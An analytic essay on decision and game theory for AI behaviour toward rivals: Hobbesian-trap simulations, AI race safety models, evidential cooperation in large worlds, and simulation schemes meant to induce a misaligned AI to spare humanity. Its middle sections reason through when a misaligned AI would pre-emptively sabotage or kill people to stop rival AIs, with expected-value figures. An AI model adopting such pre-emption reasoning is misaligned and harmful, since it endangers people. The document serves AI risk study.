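Some players who claim to be doves are lying. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. They also point out that talk is useless when striking first brings such a large advantage that most players would do it even against a peaceful opponent. The AI also cannot talk to a hidden rival. Its precautions may then be the only signal the rival receives, and *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to others.

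### Simulated civilisations that cannot communicate

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, tested the idea in a simulation of two civilisations that can't exchange messages. Each occupies a random point on a square map. Its technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and better technology lets it observe and attack over greater distances. At each step, a randomly chosen civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys a weaker target within reach, and the target then starts again from nothing. Each side can measure the other's technology only roughly, and hiding weakens the signals that reveal it.

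A civilisation loses 1 point when an attack destroys it. It may also lose points for attacking, which mainly represents moral reluctance. Kuusela and Roy call civilisations "selfish" if they lose nothing by attacking and "weakly universalist" if they lose 0.1. Kuusela and Roy also vary how deeply a civilisation reasons. A shallow reasoner assumes the other side acts at random, while a deeper reasoner assumes the other side is a shallow reasoner with its own beliefs and aims.

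About a quarter of all actions were attacks when attacking carried no penalty, and about half were when it brought a reward. Typically, one strong civilisation kept attacking a weak one. Attacks became rare once they carried any penalty. Kuusela and Roy then looked at a strong civilisation whose weaker neighbour might overtake it.

| Attitude of the strong civilisation | How it reasons about its neighbour | What it does |
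|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Shallow or deeper, with a neighbour it takes to be selfish | Always attacks |
| Weakly universalist | Shallow | Attacks more often the surer it is that the neighbour will overtake it |
| Weakly universalist | Deeper, and sure that the neighbour is weakly universalist | Never attacks |
| Weakly universalist | Deeper, but gives a 50% chance that the neighbour is selfish | Sometimes attacks if it is fairly sure that the neighbour will overtake it |

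Deeper reasoning therefore prevents attacks when the strong civilisation knows its neighbour's motives, because it can work out that the neighbour, once stronger, would gain nothing by attacking. When it is unsure of those motives, it sometimes attacks even when it reasons more deeply, although both civilisations would rather not harm anyone. The effect is small and uncertain. The strong civilisation attacked in 14% to 23% of runs in the settings where it was surest that its neighbour would overtake it, with error margins of nearly 25 percentage points. It never attacked in the settings where it thought being overtaken was unlikely, so the pattern is at least consistent.

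The effect on the weaker side was clearer. A weakly universalist civilisation chose to hide at most 8% of the time when both sides knew each other's motives, but between 31% and 50% of the time when it was unsure of the other side's. Fear of a first strike can therefore lead civilisations to hide, as well as being a response to rivals that are already hidden.

The simulation is less informative about rivals whose existence is in doubt. Each civilisation knows from the start that the other exists and where it is, which Kuusela and Roy acknowledge is clearly unrealistic. The civilisations' attacks also arrive instantly and never leave survivors. Korhonen, in *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), argued that uncertainty should discourage attacks when neither of these outcomes is guaranteed, because the target might have become stronger than the attacker by the time the weapons arrived, survivors might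 want revenge, and other civilisations might notice and decide they didn't want a hostile neighbour. The simulation also leaves out trade, so neither civilisation gains from the other's survival.

An AI that hasn't located its rival can't target it directly. It could search for the rival, at the risk of revealing itself, or attack everything a rival would need, such as power stations or data centres. Attacking infrastructure would require less knowledge but harm far more bystanders, and most of that harm would occur even if the rival didn't exist.

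### Rivals that nobody has built yet

One argument that a misaligned AI would attack humanity relies on the same reasoning. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast Modern Wisdom, the AI could kill people as a side effect of its projects, to use their atoms, or because they might threaten it by building competing AIs or using nuclear weapons. Only the last possibility gives the AI a reason to target people, since the first two are forms of displacement, which needs no target.

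The argument about competing AIs starts from the premise that people who have built one superintelligence can probably build another. The second might have different goals and enough power to take resources from the first or shut it down. Stopping the builders now would be easier than fighting what they build later, so the first AI has a reason to stop them. It doesn't need to know the future rival's design or goals, only that those goals might conflict with its own. It can observe the builders directly, and AI companies announce their plans in public, so it could hardly avoid concluding that more AIs are coming.

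Unlike a hidden rival, an unbuilt one can't launch a surprise attack. The AI can therefore keep watching until a competitor is close to completion, so it has less reason to act on a vague suspicion. The AI's fear resembles that of Kuusela and Roy's strong civilisation, which worries about what a weaker neighbour will become.

The most direct objection is that preventing a rival AI doesn't require killing anyone. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that people will build a rival, and that it would lose 50 units of value if they did, for an expected loss of 30. Sabotaging chip factories would reduce the chance to 10% and the expected loss to 5, but the AI would lose 10 in the process, for a net gain of 15. Killing everyone would remove the full expected loss of 30, but the AI would lose 40 if it still needed people to run power stations and repair machines, so it would choose sabotage.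 If robots later took over that work and the loss from killing everyone fell to 5, the net gain from killing everyone would be 25, and the AI would prefer that to sabotage. The objection is therefore strongest while an AI depends on people.

Korhonen's reasons for caution also apply here. A failed attack would alert everyone to the danger and might lead them to shut the AI down or build a rival to oppose it. An AI might do better by supporting a ban on further AI development, which many people might want anyway. Thorstad's distinction between what would be useful and what an agent would actually do also matters, because an AI that cared about people at all could decide not to kill them to remove a possible competitor.

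*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone but complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't adequately spell out and defend some of their other assumptions. For pre-emption, the questionable assumptions are that the AI's goals conflict with those of any likely successor and that no milder action would protect it nearly as well.

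### A race to build the first AI

Rivals can cause a disaster even if none of them intends to attack. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

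A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, when teams don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *μ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by neglecting safety. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases.

In the **no-information** case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A laboratory can know exactly how many researchers and computers it has without knowing how hard AI is to build. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the reduction also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).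 If that figure is above 1, teams take full precautions.

Under **private information**, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful, while weak teams take risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

With **public information**, every team knows every team's capability. The leader's safety level now equals its lead over the second team, *Δ*, divided by enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1 and 0.7, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a level just below 0.2, and it would prefer a small chance of success to none. The leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.3 to remove that incentive.

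With two teams, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Importance of capability *μ* | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams have no information. Public information can be more or less dangerous than private information, depending on the race. Under private information, a reckless winner must be a weak team, and a weak team can win only if all the teams are weak. The chance of that falls roughly in proportion to 1/*μⁿ* as *μ* grows. Under public information, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/*μ*. Skilled teams can therefore be more dangerous when they know they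 are nearly equal than when they have to guess. When enmity and *μ* are both low, however, weak teams acting on private information are the greater danger.

All three cases assume that teams know how many competitors they have, but the model can be extended to a team that isn't sure it has any. Suppose that there are at most two teams, neither knows its own capability, and each thinks the other exists with probability *p*. Weighing gains against losses as before gives a safety level of *s* = *μ*(2 − *p*)/(2*pe*). With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, a team that is certain it has a rival chooses a safety level of 0.5. At *p* = 0.8 it chooses 0.75, and when *p* is two thirds or lower, it takes full precautions.

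The competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* are groups of human developers. An AI would face a similar choice if it were building its own successor, feared that another system was doing the same, and also regarded a failed successor as a disaster.

### When the leader does not always win

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score wins without exception. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

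1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its lead. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning at *m* = 2 and an 88% chance at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the original model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that no information is at least as safe as private information. But they find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when races are highly decisive. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, the change occurs at about *m* = 6. In less decisive races, luck matters more, so two closely matched states gain less by neglecting safety. When information is public, they know how close they are and quickly become more careful. Under private information, a state that fears it is weak keeps taking risks for longer.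 Public information also lets a state see when it is too far behind for racing to be worthwhile.

Historical cases illustrate the two effects. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959, so the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the United States gave its satellite programme little priority until October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed how advanced the Soviet programme was. It then sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt had encouraged American work on the atomic bomb, later wrote that he would have done nothing for it had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

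These cases show that both effects are plausible, but the races differed in too many other ways to show which is more common. In one case, secrecy about missiles led to a build-up. In another of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, secrecy about South Africa's nuclear weapons seems to have helped avoid a race.

In other race models, the answer also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state avoids a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the two states are only moderately hostile or the trailing state isn't very capable. Under those conditions, the main danger therefore comes from closely matched rivals. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when hostility is high, a wider gap can increase the risk. *The IAEA Solution* describes one possible remedy, a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries if the trailing side gives up a dangerous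 technology. A hidden rival can't join such a pact until it reveals itself.

### Why the two models disagree

The Hobbesian trap and the race model lead to different conclusions about ignorance partly because different things are unknown in each. In the trap, an agent doesn't know whether its rival is hostile, and proof that the rival is peaceful would remove the reason to attack. In the race, the teams know how much they dislike one another but may not know how capable each team is. If two teams learn that they are nearly equal, both have a reason to neglect safety.

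| What the AI does not know | Effect in the Hobbesian trap | Effect in the race |
|---|---|---|
| That a rival is possible at all | It has no reason to strike | It has no reason to neglect safety |
| Whether a possible rival exists | A lower probability makes a strike less likely | A lower probability makes it more careful |
| Whether an existing rival is hostile | Can cause a strike | Not included, because enmity is known |
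| How capable the rival is | Fear of being overtaken can cause a strike | Safer in very decisive races, often more dangerous in others |

Keeping an AI unaware of rivals would work in both models, as long as it never encountered evidence of them. Giving it partial information is riskier, because an AI that has learned only that rivals probably exist might strike first, whereas knowing their motives might stop it.

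Information about motives is also hard to separate from information about capability. Suppose an inspector reports that a secret AI project has no plans to attack but is only weeks behind the leader. The first finding would ease the fear behind the Hobbesian trap, but in a decisive race the second would give both sides a reason to cut back on safety. The inspector could withhold the second finding, but the leader might not believe assurances about a system's intentions without learning something about what it can do.

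## Cooperation with distant agents that reason alike

A hidden rival may give an AI a reason to attack or hurry because the two could one day meet. But other agents may be too far away to ever exchange signals with the AI, so neither side can threaten the other or find out what it did. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that an agent should help such distant agents if they reason as it does, because its choice to help is evidence that they make the same choice.

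### Hofstadter's game

The idea comes from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in *Scientific American* in 1983. He asked 20 people, who couldn't consult one another, to choose between cooperating and defecting. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) uses a simplified version in which a player who cooperates earns $2 for each of the 19 others, and a player who defects earns $5 for themselves. Defecting earns a player more whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

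Hofstadter argued that rational players should cooperate. Schoolchildren who correctly work out 507 divided by 13 all get the same answer. If the game also has a single rational answer, all rational players will reach it, so each player is working out what everyone will do. Hofstadter called this superrationality, where "super" refers to including everyone, not to exceptional intelligence.

Most of his own players disagreed, with fourteen defecting and six cooperating, and some of the cooperators had other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected. One defector assumed that everyone thought as he did and noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate, which made defecting profitable. He accepted that the players were alike but still treated their choices as fixed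 when he made his own.

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because they are rarely similar enough and usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He therefore applies the idea to agents about whom there is almost no other evidence.

### The argument for ECL

The argument has five premises:

1. The universe is large enough to contain a vast number of civilisations that can never affect one another.
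2. Some agents in those civilisations make decisions much as this agent does, but have different goals.
3. An agent should consider what its choice indicates about other agents' choices, as well as what its choice causes.
4. The agents care about what happens in distant places.
5. Each agent can sometimes do more for the others' goals than it gives up by its own.

If all five are true, an agent that helps with other agents' goals should expect more of them to help with its own.

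Oesterheld thinks the first premise is probably true. He cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called a spatially infinite universe the simplest and most popular cosmological model. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, would also provide enough agents. In informal polls, between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted it.

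The second premise requires that similar reasoning can serve different goals. A decision theory tells an agent how to pursue its goals, not which goals to have. Oesterheld imagines 20 sadists playing Hofstadter's game, where the prize is hours of torturing someone instead of money. If they reason alike, they should cooperate, which results in more torture. ECL is therefore good for the goals of those who take part, but it can be terrible for everyone else.

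The fourth premise rules out some agents, such as an AI that only wants to increase a number in its own memory. It would gain nothing from anything that happened in a distant galaxy, whereas an AI that wants paperclips to exist anywhere in the universe would gain from a paperclip factory there.

The fifth premise is plausible because returns diminish. Oesterheld describes an agent that wants to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It could achieve 1 more unit of its own goal or produce 100 units for agents that value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent that loves art may live among masterpieces and widespread misery, and could relieve some of that misery with little effort. The two agents achieve more of both goals if each works on what its own world lacks.

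Cooperation can work even if the agent that receives help cannot return it. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If they reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will help A. Pretending to help would be useless, because nobody is watching and the pretence would be evidence that the others are pretending too.

### How strong the correlation must be

Suppose there are *N* + 1 agents, each with its own goals. Each can give up 1 unit, measured by its own values, to create 2 units that the other *N* agents' values share equally. If one agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by *r*, its expected gain from them is

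*N* × *r* × (2/*N*) = 2*r*.

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, so it is worthwhile when *r* is above 0.5. *N* cancels out because a larger population contains more cooperators but leaves each agent a smaller share of what they produce. If the agreement rate is *q*, as in the example of the copy, then *r* = 2*q* − 1, so cooperating is worthwhile when *q* is above 75%.

A weaker correlation is enough to justify helping when the helper gives up little relative to what the other agent gains. In Oesterheld's formula for two agents, the other's gain must exceed the helper's loss divided by the correlation, *r*. At an agreement rate of 80%, *r* is 0.6, so the gain must be more than five thirds of the loss. If giving up 1 unit creates 100 for the other agent, *r* only has to exceed 0.01.

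Oesterheld also argues that weak correlations can be enough because there are so many agents. If an agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, the agent can expect 10 million more cooperators. But in the example above, each of those 10 million gives the agent only two billionths of a unit, for a total of 0.02. Having more agents helps when many of them can enjoy the same benefit in full. In Hofstadter's game, a cooperator gives $2 to every other player, so *r* only has to exceed 5/38, or about 0.13. With a million players, *r* would only have to exceed about 0.0000025. Reducing suffering might be similar, because everyone who cares about suffering could value the same act in full.

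An agent may also doubt that the others exist. If it assigns probability *p* to the universe being large enough to contain them, it will cooperate in the first example only if *pr* exceeds 0.5. At *p* = 0.6, *r* must be above about 0.83, and an agent that is certain it is alone will never cooperate. ECL therefore passes the formal test for dependence on unobserved agents, at least for an evidential reasoner.

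### What the agent has to know

The agent needs to know which goals are common among similar reasoners, but not who or where they are. Suppose an AI can spend spare resources either on preventing suffering, which it thinks 60% of similar reasoners value, or on making green triangles, which it thinks 1% value. If the projects are otherwise equal, it should prevent suffering.

Mistakes about other agents' goals can make cooperation worthless. If only a fraction *a* of what the agents produce is what others want, cooperation in the first example requires *r* to exceed 1/(2*a*). At *a* = 0.8, *r* must be above 0.625. If *a* is 0.5 or lower, even perfect correlation brings no gain. Oesterheld suggests studying biological and cultural evolution to estimate what evolved beings tend to value. Such research could support broad guesses, such as that many species dislike pain, but it is unlikely to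 reveal an alien civilisation's detailed ideals.

Learning what particular agents have chosen can make cooperation less likely. Oesterheld imagines a player in Hofstadter's game who is about to mail a vote to cooperate. A postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting the votes tells the player that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice now gives almost no new evidence about theirs, so *r* falls close to zero and defecting becomes better. If the postal worker gives every player a prediction, they may all defect for this reason. Even a prediction that everyone else will cooperate would remove the evidential reason to cooperate.

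People sometimes behave in a way that fits this pattern. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992), players defected 97% of the time when they knew the other person had defected, 84% when they knew the other person had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. Oesterheld notes that superrational reasoning could explain the difference, but the standard explanation is that people were reasoning inconsistently.

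An agent can protect cooperation by committing to it before hearing the news. Under some decision theories, called updateless, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned the new facts, so it would still cooperate after meeting the postal worker. For an evidential reasoner that is not updateless, research into which goals are common could help cooperation, but research into who actually cooperates could end it.

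### How acausal trade differs

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that never communicate, each acting on its model of the other. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of common objections and replies, distinguishes it from ECL by the agents' reasoning. A trader helps another agent on the condition that the other does something in return, whereas an agent practising ECL helps because its decision is evidence that similar agents will help.

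Suppose two AI systems know each other's source code, and each cooperates only if it predicts that the other will. The first must then predict what the second predicts about the first, and so on without end. Oesterheld cites work by Barasz and colleagues (2014) showing that programs with access to each other's code can sometimes escape this loop and cooperate. *Acausal normalcy* describes another possibility, in which agents use general arguments about each other instead of nested simulations.

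In acausal trade, detailed knowledge of a partner helps a trader check that the partner will keep the bargain. But an AI can't obtain the source code of a mind outside its observable universe, so it could only imagine a partner and hope that a real one matched closely enough. A reader commenting on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (ECL) points out that ECL needs no check on the partner and that learning a lot about the other agent may even be harmful. In ECL, the agent can study its own reasoning and infer how similar agents would decide.

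### Bargaining without contact

Agents that want to cooperate must still choose a compromise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, models this choice as bargaining between players who are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. The players never negotiate, so each must work out alone which compromise the others would choose.

The model adapts Harsanyi's idea of types. A player's type includes its values and its situation, and *p*(*t′* | *t*) is the probability that a player of type *t* gives to any other player having type *t′*. Let *u*(*t′*, *t*) be the value that a player of type *t′* produces by the standards of type *t*. With *n* players, the expected utility of type *t* is

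*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) × *u*(*t′*, *t*),

where the sum covers all types, including *t* itself. The first term is what the player produces for itself, and it hardly matters when *n* is large. A compromise benefits the player if it gains more from other types' cooperation than it loses when players of its own type cooperate, with each type weighted by how common the player thinks it is. If the player is certain that everyone shares its type, there is nothing to trade.

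The formula assumes that the value produced in different places adds up. It would suit an agent that wants to maximize total happiness, but not one that cares about average happiness across the universe.

Treutlein illustrates the effect of beliefs with two types that have equal resources and can divide them between their own goals and the other type's. The table covers this case for two kinds of diminishing returns. In the square-root case, four times the resources produce twice the value. The logarithmic case assumes that each player has 100 units of resources and that *x* units produce a value of ln(1 + *x*).

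| Each type's belief that another player has the other type | Resources given away, square-root returns | Gain from trade, square-root returns | Resources given away, logarithmic returns | Gain from trade, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

With square-root returns, lowering the belief from 50% to 25% removes almost seven eighths of the gain. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease" because each player expects fewer partners and each partner gives away less. Logarithmic returns diminish faster, so trade remains more valuable when partners seem rare.

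To reach an outcome where no player can gain without another losing, all the players must maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, so they need to agree on the weights. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over what they would have had without a deal. If two players who would otherwise get nothing divide 10 units, an equal split gives a product of 25, while a split of 6 and 4 gives 24. The solution follows from a few plausible principles, so it might be a focal point, an option that agents choose without contact because it stands out to all of them.

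Treutlein also uses a "dependency equilibrium", in which every action a player might take has the best expected payoff, given what that action indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one example. Treutlein proves that an outcome is also a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every player as an ordinary equilibrium and better for some. Cooperation can therefore be stable under evidential reasoning. But so many compromises meet the condition that it doesn't determine which one the players should choose.

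One difficulty is deciding what "without a deal" means when no one proposes one. Groups of players may also do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only with one another. In Treutlein's model, a stable compromise always exists if such a group expects the remaining players to respond in the most damaging way that is still efficient for those players. If the remaining players would instead return to pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable compromise, because cooperation between two players can harm a third.

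### What ECL might mean for AI

ECL could lead an AI to spare people even if it didn't care about them. Suppose that leaving an inhabited planet alone sets an AI's goals back by 10 units and advances distant agents' values by 30 in total, and that those agents have similar opportunities to help the AI's goals. By the reasoning above, the AI should spare the planet if *r* exceeds one third. The inhabitants benefit because enough of the agents that reason like the AI care about them, so they don't need to offer anything or reason like the AI themselves. If the distant agents preferred to use the planet for something else, ECL would give the AI a reason to destroy it.

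Oesterheld suggests that developers should try to make an AI reason well about decision theory and let it work out any compromise for itself. It could then correct its designers' mistakes, and it could stop making sacrifices if it discovered that nobody else existed. The AI's original goals would still matter, because they would affect which compromise similar agents reached.

The same reasoning might support cooperation between people and distant misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals are very different from those their makers intended. People can't reach those systems, but they may be able to influence the goals of any misaligned AI they accidentally build on Earth. They could try to give it goals that distant AIs would also like to see fulfilled. In return, some distant AIs might leave resources for the values of species like ours. In a related proposal, Oesterheld suggests giving an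 AI backup goals that are easy to combine with others, in case the attempt to give it human values fails.

The two sides would face very different choices, since people would be deciding how to train a machine while a distant AI might be deciding what to do with a galaxy. Finnveden (2023), in *Asymmetric ECL*, handles such differences by defining actions broadly, so that an action can be a decision to become more inclined to help the value systems of agents whose decisions plausibly correlate with one's own. A person and an AI could both make that decision but carry it out differently. Finnveden uses this approach to derive a formula for when two groups can make a deal that benefits both.

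People's decisions are probably less correlated with those of distant AIs than with those of evolved aliens, whose minds and circumstances are likely to be more like ours. Even if the correlation were perfect, people would have little reason to let an AI take over. If human values lost 100 units from a takeover and distant AIs' values gained 20, both sides would do better by avoiding such exchanges. Helping distant AIs would make sense only when it required very little sacrifice from people, and nobody yet knows which goals those AIs would have.

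### Whether agents correlate mostly with their own kind

The first example assumed that every agent had different goals. In a large universe, many similar reasoners would share the agent's goals. If the agent cooperates, that is evidence that they also spend resources on other goals, which is a loss by the agent's own values.

Suppose there are two equally large groups with different goals, and each member can either produce 1 unit for its own group's goal or cooperate by producing 2 for the other's. If an agent's cooperation raises the probability of cooperation by *s* for each member of its own group and by *r* for each member of the other, its expected gain per pair of agents is about 2*r* − *s*. With *r* and *s* both at 0.5, the agent gains 0.5. If *r* is only 0.1 and *s* is still 0.5, it loses 0.3. Cooperation is worthwhile only if the ratio of *r* to *s* exceeds one half, so even very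 weak correlations are enough if they are almost as strong across groups as within them.

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that, on his model of decision-making, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He concludes that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) may not change what humans or early AIs should do, and that the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences.

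*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a 2023 essay on whether ECL should change which causes people support, makes a similar case in more detail. For two agents' decisions to correlate, they must accept compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways, and have encountered compatible evidence. Human reasoning is so unstable that a person's mood, or who presents an argument, might change the conclusion. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike probably have a common ancestor, because separate evolution rarely produces such a close match. Similarly, agents whose decisions match closely probably have similar origins and therefore similar values. The few with different values may be unusual, so their goals would be hard to guess from those of other agents that accept ECL.

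Supporters of ECL can reply that the argument for it is nearly the same whatever one's goals are. An art lover and someone who wants to reduce suffering can follow the same steps, so either one's decision could be evidence about the other's. Oesterheld also suggests that two AI systems built on the same decision theory might correlate more than two humans do. The required ratio of *r* to *s* also falls when a small sacrifice produces a large benefit. If giving up 1 unit creates 100 for the other group, *r* only has to exceed one hundredth of *s*.

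These replies show that values need not prevent correlation, but they don't show how strong the correlation is. Hofstadter's players showed that following the same argument doesn't guarantee reaching the same conclusion. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* takes an optimistic view, arguing that very different agents could all make the same general commitment to help one another's goals. It also mentions unpublished work arguing that differences between agents' options make ECL irrelevant. Until someone finds a reliable way to estimate the ratio, DiGiovanni's objection is a strong reason not to make large sacrifices for ECL.

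### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist rejects ECL even if all agents correlate perfectly, for the same reason that they would defect against an exact copy of themselves. Many philosophers take the causal side in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing a small prize. A reliable predictor has put a larger prize in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

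The main worry about evidential reasoning is that it confuses symptoms with causes. Suppose a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum offers some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is clearly sensible because it lowers the risk of death in both groups, but it is also evidence of having the gene, so an evidential reasoner might avoid it.

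Oesterheld replies that this correlation comes from a gene, while the correlation in ECL comes from agents reasoning the same way. Under some decision theories, only correlation from shared reasoning should affect a choice. Even an evidential reasoner might chew the gum. If the gene works by creating a craving, a person who already knows whether they have the craving learns little more about their genes from a deliberate choice based on the medical study.

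Causal decision theory also gives strange advice in some cases. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which a player must choose between two bets on whether the past state of the world would cause the player to take Bet 2.

| | The past caused the player to take Bet 2 | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Take Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

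The player can't change the past, and Bet 1 pays 9 more in either column, so Ahmed argues that a causal reasoner must take it. But anyone who takes Bet 1 should expect to lose 1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 should expect to win 1. Defenders of causal decision theory have proposed changes to the theory for this case, and some question whether the case is a genuine decision problem.

A causal reasoner might choose to become more cooperative. If it knew that someone would copy it tomorrow and make the copies play Hofstadter's game, it would commit tonight to cooperating, because that would cause its copies to cooperate too. This reasoning doesn't extend to most of ECL, because distant civilisations are not copies of the AI's future self. Experience can't settle the dispute, because if two identical agents cooperate and do well, a causal theorist can still say that each would have done better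 by defecting while the other cooperated.

Someone unsure which theory is right might still cooperate because the stakes are much larger under evidential decision theory. Philosophers call this argument the evidentialist's wager. Suppose an AI gives evidential decision theory a 1% chance of being right, and there are a million agents in each of the two groups above. If *r* and *s* are both 0.01, cooperating gains about 10,000 units under evidential decision theory and loses 1 under causal decision theory. Weighted by the AI's confidence in each theory, the expected gain is about 99 units. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that someone very confident in causal decision theory could reasonably distrust such a wager, but doubts that such confidence is justified.

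The wager also depends on the ratio that DiGiovanni disputes. If *s* stays at 0.01 but *r* falls to 0.004, cooperating loses about 2,000 units under evidential decision theory. The larger stakes then give the AI a reason to pursue its own goals.

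## Simulation arguments for sparing humanity

An AI that rejected ECL might still spare people if it suspected that its world was a simulation. Whoever ran the simulation could watch the AI and reward it for leaving people alive. This suspicion could protect people even if no simulators exist, because an AI in the real world would also spare them if it thought a simulation likely enough and the reward large enough.

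Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this idea in 2007 on SL4, an early online forum about advanced AI. Bostrom briefly discussed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture", in which an AI changes its behavior because it thinks it may be in a simulation. Nate Soares argued against several such schemes in his essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Matolcsi (2024) replied to Soares in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, presenting the version he considered strongest.

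### Matolcsi's scheme

Suppose that people succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values, and that they go on to settle much of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that they spend a small part of their resources as follows:

1. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. Each simulation must be good enough to fool an AI that is only just capable of taking over its world. If computers can't manage this, the simulators can use real planets with a false sky.
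2. They wait for a misaligned AI to take over a simulated world, and they watch what it does.
3. To earn a reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes much more intelligent or tries to find out whether its world is real.
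4. If the AI complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe.
5. If it harms people or investigates first, the simulators stop it. The most it can then expect is a computer to run on.

Suppose people fail and a misaligned AI takes over the real world. It can't tell its situation from a simulated one, so it has a reason to follow the same rules. Once it has changed its code, it is free to expand into space. As its territory grows, it will become more confident that its world is real, because few simulators would simulate so much, but by then the restriction will already be part of its code.

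The scheme depends on the AI acting before it investigates whether it is in a simulation. An AI that could check first would spare people only in simulations, leaving the real population unprotected. The simulators therefore have to withhold the reward from an AI that checks first, unlike in the earlier example of an AI expanding into new territory, where a survey could save the inhabitants.

### The odds of being in a simulation

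Suppose there is one real AI and *N* simulated copies, and none of them can tell which it is. If each gives equal weight to being any of the *N* + 1, its credence that it is in a simulation is

*N*/(*N* + 1).

With nine copies, the credence is 90%. With 999 copies, it is 99.9%.

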